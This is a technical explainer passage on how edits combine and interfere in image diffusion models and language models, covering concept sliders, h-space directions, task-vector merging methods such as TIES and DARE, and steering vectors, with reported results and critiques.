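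It has limits, though. If young people with grey hair are rare in the training pictures, the model may draw an older face for that prompt, which shrinks the difference in age. The method also needs a pair of prompts for every combination of preserved attributes, so preserving five races, two genders, two hair colors and the presence or absence of glasses takes 40 pairs for one slider. Gandikota and colleagues would like an automatic way to choose what to preserve.

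They tested the age slider on 2,500 pictures. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, measured how far the picture had moved towards the requested edit. LPIPS, a perceptual distance between two pictures, measured how much the whole picture had changed. Their "interference" is the share of pictures in which the person's race or gender changed. (The paper calls it a percentage but prints values such as 0.10, presumably meaning 10%.)

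| Method | Gain in CLIP score | Change in picture (LPIPS) | Race or gender changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept slider | 3.93 | 0.06 | 10% |
| Without preserved concepts | 3.39 | 0.17 | 36% |
| Without the low-rank limit | 3.18 | 0.23 | 19% |
| Summed noise predictions | 3.14 | 0.13 | 38% |
| Prompt-to-Prompt, which edits the prompt and reuses attention patterns | 1.10 | 0.15 | 33% |

Without the preserved concepts, the slider changed race or gender about as often as summed noise predictions did. The slider's advantage on this measure therefore comes from the matched prompts, not from storing the edit in the weights. The developer could use the same matched prompts when summing noise predictions, but each step would need more passes.

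The measure also covers the kind of attribute that Gandikota and colleagues preserved, since their example of what to hold fixed while editing age is race names. It doesn't count changes such as glasses or grey hair. LPIPS would register those, but it doesn't distinguish unwanted changes from the wrinkles the user asked for.

Projection has a more general form in Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*. They treat a concept as a subspace of a representation, identify the part of the representation that belongs to the concept, and edit that part algebraically. If P projects onto the subspace for age, ε₀ is the prediction for the original prompt and ε₁ the one for "old person", an edit of this kind is

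ε' = ε₀ + P(ε₁ − ε₀)

Any glasses the new prompt would introduce then have no effect, as long as the age subspace doesn't include them. The difficulty is now finding a subspace that contains all of age and nothing else. Wang and colleagues illustrate their approach with examples from Stable Diffusion.

### Fifty sliders at once

Gandikota and colleagues write that more than 50 sliders can be combined without degrading the output. Their evidence is a series of pictures in which they add sliders one after another, up to 50. The pictures look coherent, whereas plain addition of three vectors in Deng's language model did not give coherent output. But the interference figures above are for the age slider alone. The series doesn't show whether the first slider still has its full effect once 49 others are active, or whether a later slider has undone the effect of an earlier one, for example by bringing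 back glasses that it removed.

Small side effects could add up across that many sliders. If each of 50 sliders independently changed the person's race or gender in 1% of pictures, about 39% of pictures would show at least one such change.

SliderSpace chooses the sliders so that they differ from one another. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, generate about 5,000 pictures from one prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and convert each into a CLIP vector. They then compute the directions in which these vectors vary most, which are orthogonal by construction, and train one adapter per direction. With vᵢ for a direction and Δφᵢ for the change that slider i causes in the CLIP vector, the training loss is

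L = Σ [1 − cos(Δφᵢ, vᵢ)]

The loss measures each slider on its own, so it makes their separate effects orthogonal without testing the sliders together. It also ignores the size of each effect. Users can't request a particular attribute and have to see which ones the method finds.

Most tests in the evaluation combined three randomly chosen sliders per picture. In one comparison, users found the results more diverse than those of the unmodified model 72.4% of the time and more useful 66% of the time. Another test used FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Random sliders lowered the FID of a fast, simplified model from 15.5 to 12.1, close to the 11.7 of the full model it came from. The pictures matched their prompts about as well as before.

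Combining a few sliders doesn't generally ruin the pictures. But variety and realism don't measure interference, because the pictures could still be varied and realistic if one slider always overrode the other two.

Other recent methods adapt the idea to newer generators. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains a single adapter that turns the lights in a scene on or off depending on its sign. The underlying model predicts a velocity, the direction in which the picture should move, instead of the noise. *SphereEdit* (2026) represents attributes as directions on a sphere and places an edit between two or more of them. Moving along the sphere from one attribute towards another weakens the first, so two attributes can't both have full strength.

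### Directions in h-space

In image diffusion models, the closest equivalent of a steering vector is an edit to the activations. Many diffusion models use a U-Net, a network that compresses the picture into a small grid of features and then expands it again. *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) adds a change Δh to the features in this small grid and calls the space of these features h-space.

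They report that scaling Δh scales the attribute, even with negative coefficients that they hadn't used in training, and that adding several changes produces several attributes. They show one face with all eight combinations of three edits (young, sad and Neanderthal-like), including the unedited face. Testing for interference requires these combinations, but they show only the pictures and don't score the attributes. Their user study compares the method with another editor and doesn't compare combined edits with single ones.

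A small network computes each change, Δh, from the current features and the time step, so unlike a fixed vector, the change can adapt to the picture. Averaging Δh over 20 pictures gave almost identical results for faces like those in the training data, which suggests that a fixed vector would often be enough.

Kwon and colleagues also found a kind of cancellation that has no counterpart in language models. Each denoising step combines an estimate of the finished picture with a term that points back towards the noisy one. Both depend on the predicted noise, and shifting that prediction changes them in opposite directions, so the changes nearly cancel. Suppose noise makes up half of the picture's variance and each step of the original noising process added 0.1%. Shifting the prediction by 1 in both terms then moves the next picture by only 0.0007, while shifting it only in the estimate moves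 the next picture by 0.7. Kwon and colleagues therefore apply Δh only when computing the estimate.

But the calculation covers a single step, and shifts in the same direction add up over hundreds of steps. Composable Diffusion and concept sliders both change the whole noise prediction and still alter the picture. The special treatment takes two passes through the network per step, and *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) finds that rescaling the direction in h-space gives very similar edits without it.

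Later work qualifies the claim that one direction works for every picture. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) finds directions for each picture separately. These directions overlap heavily between pictures, so the paper averages them into global ones, but an average can point outside the range of directions available around a particular picture.

The evidence is mixed on how stable features are across time steps. In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), features from different artists' pictures stay in separate clusters as the noise increases, but *SCALEX* (2025) describes features recorded during ordinary generation as noisy and highly dependent on the step. Both can be true, since clusters may remain distinct while they move. Separate clusters show that the features identify a style, but they don't establish that adding two styles would work.

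*The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) points out that h-space doesn't contain all the information in a U-Net. Some of it bypasses the network's narrowest point, so two edits that look independent in h-space may still interact elsewhere. Newer image generators often use transformers, which have no such narrow point. *FluxSpace* (2025) edits the outputs of their attention layers, which gradually add content to the picture's representation. This is closer to how a language model's layers write to the residual stream, so results from these generators may transfer to language models better than results from h-space.

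### Where images differ from text

Overlapping edits combine by the same arithmetic in image and text models, but image models offer two ways to keep edits separate that text models largely lack.

Sliders can be applied at different stages of image generation, because a diffusion model works on the whole picture at every step, settling the coarse layout early and the fine detail late. Gandikota and colleagues leave their sliders off for the first steps, which preserves the layout but weakens the sliders' effect somewhat. A developer could likewise apply a slider for the setting early and one for skin texture late. By contrast, a language model normally can't revise a token once it has written it, so a brevity vector applied late can't shorten the sentences already written. A diffusion model's repeated steps can also do harm, because small unwanted effects can accumulate over them.

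Edits can also be separated in space. *SphereEdit* uses the model's attention to confine an edit to the relevant region, so that lipstick affects only the lips. Edits in separate regions come close to the condition under which summed scores are correct. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues observed that combinations usually fail when the objects are in the center, where they would occupy the same pixels. In text, by contrast, warmth and brevity both affect nearly every sentence of a reply. The nearest equivalents in images are attributes such as age and lighting, which no mask can separate.

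Interference is also easier to measure in images, because a developer can start every run from the same noise and get nearly the same picture apart from the edit. The insurer could test an age slider and a smile slider with the same four runs it would use for a pair of steering vectors, then score the pictures with classifiers for age, smiling, glasses and hair color. Repeating this for pairs drawn from a stack of 50 sliders would test the claim, which can't be settled just by looking at the pictures.

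## Adding and merging changes to model weights

Concept sliders store an edit in the weights of an image model. Developers of language models do much the same when they fine-tune, which means training an existing model further on examples of what they want. With θ₀ for the original weights and θ₁ for the weights after fine-tuning, the difference is called a task vector:

τ = θ₁ − θ₀

A developer who has fine-tuned several copies of one model can add all their task vectors to the original, with a shared strength λ:

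θ = θ₀ + λ Σ τᵢ

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, tried this on the image model CLIP with eight tasks, such as recognizing traffic signs or classifying satellite pictures. Adding two task vectors kept 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models, and the best sum of all eight kept 91.2%. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. This cut its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size had almost no effect on toxicity or perplexity.

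The cosine similarities between the eight task vectors were mostly close to zero and were highest for tasks that share a skill, such as reading digits. Ilharco and colleagues suspect that adding the vectors works because they are nearly orthogonal, and the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls near-orthogonality a critical assumption of the method. But two random directions in a space of 100 million dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0001, so a cosine that looks negligible may still be far above chance.

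### Trimming weights and electing signs

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of interference between task vectors. In the first, a change to a weight matters to one task, but small, unimportant changes to the same weight from other tasks dilute it. In the second, two tasks need to move the same weight in opposite directions.

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes one copy of its model for German, one for brevity and one for warmth, and four of the weights change as follows:

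| Weight | German | Brief | Warm | Plain addition, λ = 0.4 | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.36 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.04 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0 |

TIES works in three steps:

1. **Trim.** It keeps the largest changes in each task vector and sets the rest to zero. Yadav and colleagues usually keep 20%. Here each task keeps its two largest.
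2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, it adds up the remaining changes and takes the sign of the total.
3. **Merge.** It averages the remaining changes that have the elected sign and ignores the others.

For weight 1, trimming removes every change except the German one, so that change keeps its full size. For weight 2, the brevity and warmth changes total 0.9 in one direction, and the German change is 0.8 in the other. Plain addition therefore leaves the weight almost where it was, while TIES moves it in the direction of brevity and warmth, which is wrong for German.

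Trimming the smaller weight changes seems harmless for single tasks. Yadav and colleagues found that, across eleven tasks, models that kept only the largest 20% of their changes performed about as well as before. The signs of the largest changes matter much more, since reversing them ruined performance. Some changes had conflicting signs even between two models, and these conflicts became more common as the researchers added more models, up to eleven.

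On seven language tasks with the model T5-large, separately fine-tuned models averaged 88.8%, compared with 73.3% for plain addition and 76.9% for TIES. In another test, with eleven tasks and much smaller sets of trained weights, TIES reached 66.4%. When Yadav and colleagues used TIES with the signs from a model trained on all eleven tasks together, the score rose to 72.0%, close to that model's 73.1%. Good signs would therefore close most of the gap between TIES and joint training, but getting them this way requires the joint training that merging is supposed to avoid.

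### Dropping changes at random

DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. With a drop rate of 90%, each change has a 90% chance of becoming zero and a 10% chance of becoming ten times as large, so its expected value stays the same.

This also lowers the cosine between task vectors, but the overlap remains. The expected dot product of two task vectors doesn't change, while added noise makes each vector about 3.2 times as long, so a cosine of 0.3 falls to about 0.03.

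In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on three small language models. They trained a low-rank adapter for each of three styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points, and archaic, sophisticated language), then merged the adapters. They also tested KnOTS, a subspace method that rewrites all the adapters in a shared set of orthogonal directions before another method merges them. The scores are the percentage of replies in which a classifier found a requested style, averaged over single styles, pairs and all three together.

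| Merging method | Replies with the requested style |
|---|---|
| DARE, then plain addition | 78.5 |
| Plain addition | 78.2 |
| DARE, then TIES | 77.8 |
| KnOTS, then TIES | 64.6 |
| TIES | 60.9 |

TIES did far worse than plain addition here, probably because of its trimming step. When DARE is applied first, only about 10% of the changes remain, so keeping the largest 20% removes nothing, and TIES does almost as well as addition. If an adapter's changes follow a bell curve, the largest 20% account for about 65% of its effect, so trimming alone would weaken each style by about a third.

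### More tasks and longer training

Yadav and colleagues found that addition and TIES both lost almost no accuracy when merging two tasks, but that every method lost accuracy as the number of tasks grew. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) offers a proof that merging has an upper limit. It argues that the usable part of the weight space fills up quickly, and that beyond some number of specialized models, or experts, adding another hardly helps.

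*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how merging experts affects prediction loss, using models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and experts in nine subject areas. Merging five experts gives about 85% of the possible improvement in loss, and merging six gives about 90%. With all nine merged, the loss falls from 0.739 in the smallest model to 0.430 in the largest. The paper concludes that larger models are easier to merge, but this drop alone doesn't show that, because larger models also predict text better without any merging.

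Results from one large model support the conclusion better, although the figures are the developer's own. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a model with 111 billion parameters, gives an average loss of 1.8% after plain linear merging, compared with the separate experts, and the largest loss was in code.

Training the experts for longer can make merging worse. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), image models trained for 2,048 steps averaged 90.0% on their own tasks, compared with 88.4% after 256 steps. But merging the less-trained models gave about 3% higher accuracy with addition, TIES or DARE, and about 1% higher with subspace-based methods. The gap was larger for language tasks.

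Merging behaviors can fail with far fewer task vectors than merging subject areas. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to be evil, to hallucinate or to flatter, then subtracted the resulting task vectors to suppress these traits. With one task vector subtracted, the model still solved about 76% of the GSM8K word problems. With two it solved 64 to 72%, and with all three only 33%. The hallucination score also rose, from 26 out of 100 with only the hallucination vector subtracted to 45 with all three. A Qwen model still solved 74% of the GSM8K problems after the same procedure, so such a large drop isn't inevitable.

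### Tasks that never meet

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, give an exact condition for adding task vectors without interference. Let f(x; θ) be the model's output on input x. If x belongs to task i, then

f(x; θ₀ + Σ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀ + αᵢτᵢ)

When a traffic-sign vector is merged with vectors for other tasks, the merged model should behave on traffic signs as if it contained only the traffic-sign vector. On inputs that belong to no task, it should behave like the original model. "Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space" shows that this is equivalent to splitting the model into one function per task, each of which is zero outside that task's inputs, and calls this property weight disentanglement.

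A model can have this property without being linear in its weights. To test whether linearity explains task arithmetic anyway, they replaced the model with its linear approximation:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

where ∇f is the slope of the output with respect to the weights. They then tried fine-tuning this approximation itself, which is called training in the tangent space. The table gives the results of adding all eight task vectors in the smallest and largest CLIP models. "Kept" is the accuracy as a share of what each model reached on its own task.

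| Method | Smallest: accuracy | Kept | Largest: accuracy | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 | 76.5 | 85.1 | 88.8 |
| Linear approximation after ordinary fine-tuning | 57.1 | 81.9 | 75.2 | 90.0 |
| Tangent-space fine-tuning | 76.5 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 93.5 |

The middle row shows that ordinary task vectors rely on nonlinear effects, since accuracy falls sharply without them. The bottom row shows that models trained without these effects merge better. Their task vectors are also better for removing an unwanted task. On the smallest model, subtracting one lowered accuracy on that task to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% for a vector from ordinary fine-tuning, with a similar loss of accuracy on other tasks.

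The method loses some accuracy on single tasks. Dividing each accuracy by the share kept suggests single-task accuracy of roughly 90% instead of 93% for the smallest model and 95% instead of 96% for the largest. These are crude estimates, because an average of ratios isn't the ratio of two averages. Each prediction also takes more computation, since it needs the term τ · ∇f.

Linearity doesn't guarantee disentanglement. In a linear model, the interaction term is always zero, but a task vector for satellite images can still change the output on traffic signs. In ordinary CLIP, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that adding a second task vector changed few predictions at small coefficients and many more at coefficients above 1.

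The condition assumes that no input belongs to two tasks. This is true of traffic signs and satellite pictures, and it makes merging those tasks much easier than what the insurer wants, which is a single reply that is in German, brief and warm. A model that achieves only one of the three has failed. The 91.2% for eight image tasks is therefore poor evidence that eight attributes could be combined in one text.

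### A weight change that acts like a steering vector

A rank-1 change to a weight matrix W, written αsqᵀ, works like a rank-1 concept slider. For an input z, it adds α(q · z)s to the layer's output, so s acts as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. To get an ordinary steering vector, a developer would instead add αs to the layer's bias, the fixed vector that some layers add to every output.

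A full task vector consists of many such changes in many layers. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) finds that adding two task vectors to a model nevertheless gives activations close to the sum of the activations from two models, each with one of the task vectors. Adding weights therefore has roughly the same effect as adding activations, although the paper does not explain why adding activations lets a model do both tasks.

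The same algebra explains how task vectors can be orthogonal while steering vectors overlap. The dot product of two rank-1 changes, taken over all their weights, is

(s₁ · s₂)(q₁ · q₂)

If q₁ and q₂ are orthogonal, this is zero even when s₁ and s₂ are identical. Both changes then push activations in the same direction, but in response to different features of the input. That works well for traffic signs and satellite pictures, where only one change responds at a time. A customer's question about vaccinations would have to activate both the German and the brevity changes, so the overlap between s₁ and s₂ would matter again.

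### Weight edits made from steering vectors

Perin and colleagues turn a steering vector into a weight edit without any fine-tuning. They use the mean-difference vector, scaled to length 1, as s. To find q, they break W into orthogonal input directions vᵢ, each with a number σᵢ for how strongly W amplifies it. With μ for the average input to the layer,

q = Σ ±σᵢvᵢ, where each sign is that of μ · vᵢ

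The signs ensure that the average input pushes the output towards the attribute. The edit has the same overall size as W, so a coefficient of 0.04 changes the weights by 4%.

Suppose W amplifies the first of two input numbers by 2 and the second by 1, and the average input is (1, −3). Then q is (2, −1), and the average input gives a strength of 2 + 3 = 5. But the edit is guaranteed to push toward the attribute only for the average input. An input of (−1, 1) gives a strength of −2 − 1 = −3, so the edit pushes it away from the attribute.

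Perin and colleagues prove that adding two such edits is the same as making one edit from the sum of the two steering vectors. Since q doesn't depend on s, this follows by factoring: s₁qᵀ + s₂qᵀ = (s₁ + s₂)qᵀ. The equality is exact only if both edits use the same μ, and in the experiments each trait has its own μ. It also doesn't imply that the edits' effects on the model's replies add.

To test combinations, they instructed the Llama model to be evil, hallucinate or flatter, and subtracted the edits. GPT-4.1-mini scored each trait from 0 to 100.

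| What they subtracted | Evil | Hallucination | Flattery | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 77.1 |
| The trait's own steering vector | 58.7 | 79.1 | 53.7 | 74.9 to 77.3 |
| All three steering vectors | 17.1 | 56.2 | 28.3 | 55.0 |
| The trait's own weight edit | 0.5 | 1.9 | 14.6 | 76.7 to 78.5 |
| All three weight edits | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 79.2 |

The weight edits suppress the traits far better than steering vectors do, and they damage arithmetic much less. On Qwen, three edits lowered the GSM8K score from 78.5% to 69.6%, while three steering vectors lowered it to 6.2%.

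These edits are easy to combine, however, because lowering one trait also lowers the others. Subtracting the hallucination edit alone lowered evil from 95.4 to 26.2 and flattery from 92.1 to 50.6. None of these combinations involves conflicting goals, such as the insurer's wish for more warmth with less flattery. With all three edits, Llama's replies in the flattery test scored only 61 out of 100 for coherence, a loss that the arithmetic test didn't detect.

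The comparison also gives the weight edits an advantage, since they act at 6 to 17 layers of Llama and the steering vectors act at only one. Perin and colleagues checked this for single traits by applying both methods at layer 16 over the same range of coefficients, and the weight edits still balanced the trait and general knowledge better. They conclude that this advantage comes from storing the push in the weights. The variable strength q · z is a likely reason, but the same coefficient can produce very different push sizes in the two methods.

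### Steering vectors made from weight changes

Kunda and colleagues go the other way and turn adapters into steering vectors. They treat the activation h' at a layer as a function of the adapters' strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, and keep only the linear part:

h' ≈ h + Σ sₖaₖ, where aₖ is the slope of h' with respect to sₖ at zero strength, averaged over many prompts

Each aₖ is an ordinary steering vector, and a developer combines several by adding them. The method ignores curvature. For example, if an adapter at strength s moves a coordinate by s + s², then at full strength (s = 1) the adapter moves it by 2, but the steering vector moves it by only 1. The method also replaces a slope that differs between prompts with an average. Kunda and colleagues prove that both errors are small when the second derivatives are small.

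They tested the vectors on the same three styles. As before, the scores average over all the combinations that include each style:

| Method | Qwen, 3 billion | Mistral, 7 billion | Gemma, 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged adapters, all layers | 89.4 | 76.7 | 68.5 |
| Steering vectors from these adapters, all layers | 76.4 | 32.6 | 33.7 |
| Steering vectors from adapters, one layer | 55.4 | 40.7 | 31.8 |
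| Mean-difference vectors (CAA), one layer | 24.5 | 31.6 | 26.2 |

Vectors made from adapters beat mean-difference vectors on all three models, although Kunda and colleagues ran the older methods with settings from the original papers instead of tuning them for these styles. The first two rows give a better comparison between weights and activations because they use the same adapters at the same layers. Replacing the adapters with constant vectors keeps 85% of the score on Qwen but less than half on the other two models, so a constant vector lacks much of what makes merged weights work.

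The scores don't show how much of the loss comes from combining vectors. Each style was tested once alone and in three combinations, so a vector that always worked alone but never in combination would score 25%. Mean-difference vectors produced analogies in only 2.1% of replies on average, so they must have failed at this style even alone.

### Merging remedies applied to steering vectors

Kunda and colleagues also carried a remedy for merging over to steering vectors. Their method, HeRD-Merging, adds a trained correction for each combination of adapters. For two adapters it is

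ΔW = s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + ηs₁s₂R

The matrix R has an effect only when both adapters are active, and η sets its strength. Training adjusts R so that the two adapters' effects on the next token's log-probabilities add up, apart from the rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For steering vectors, the equivalent correction is an extra vector that the developer adds only when combining those two vectors.

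The corrections raised the average steering score at one layer from 42.6 to 46.4. The gain was 9.3 points on Qwen, 1.8 on Mistral and 0.2 on Gemma, so they clearly helped only one of the three models. The number of corrections also grows quickly, from four for three attributes to 1,013 for ten, unless the developer trains only those for pairs.

TIES would suit steering vectors less well because it treats every coordinate separately. For example, the steering vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) are orthogonal, so adding them moves an activation by 1 along each direction. Their signs conflict in the first coordinate, where TIES would elect the minus sign and return (−0.8, 0.7), even without trimming. That vector moves an activation by 1.06 along the second direction but only 0.08 along the first. Orthogonal vectors with thousands of coordinates typically disagree in sign on about half of them,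 so TIES would create interference that plain addition avoids.

DARE has a different problem, because it would add noise to the steering vector. With a drop rate of 90%, the expected vector would stay the same, but the noise would be about three times as long as the vector itself. In a weight matrix, much of this noise can average out because each output sums thousands of weights multiplied by inputs. A steering vector has only one number per coordinate, so all the noise goes into the residual stream.

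Steering is also easier to adjust while the model is in use. A merged model uses the same weights for every token, so the insurer would have to switch weights to turn off brevity halfway through a reply, or only for customers who ask for detail. With steering, it could do either by changing a coefficient. However, a developer who steers has to find the right layer for every vector, while fine-tuning distributes each change over the layers automatically.
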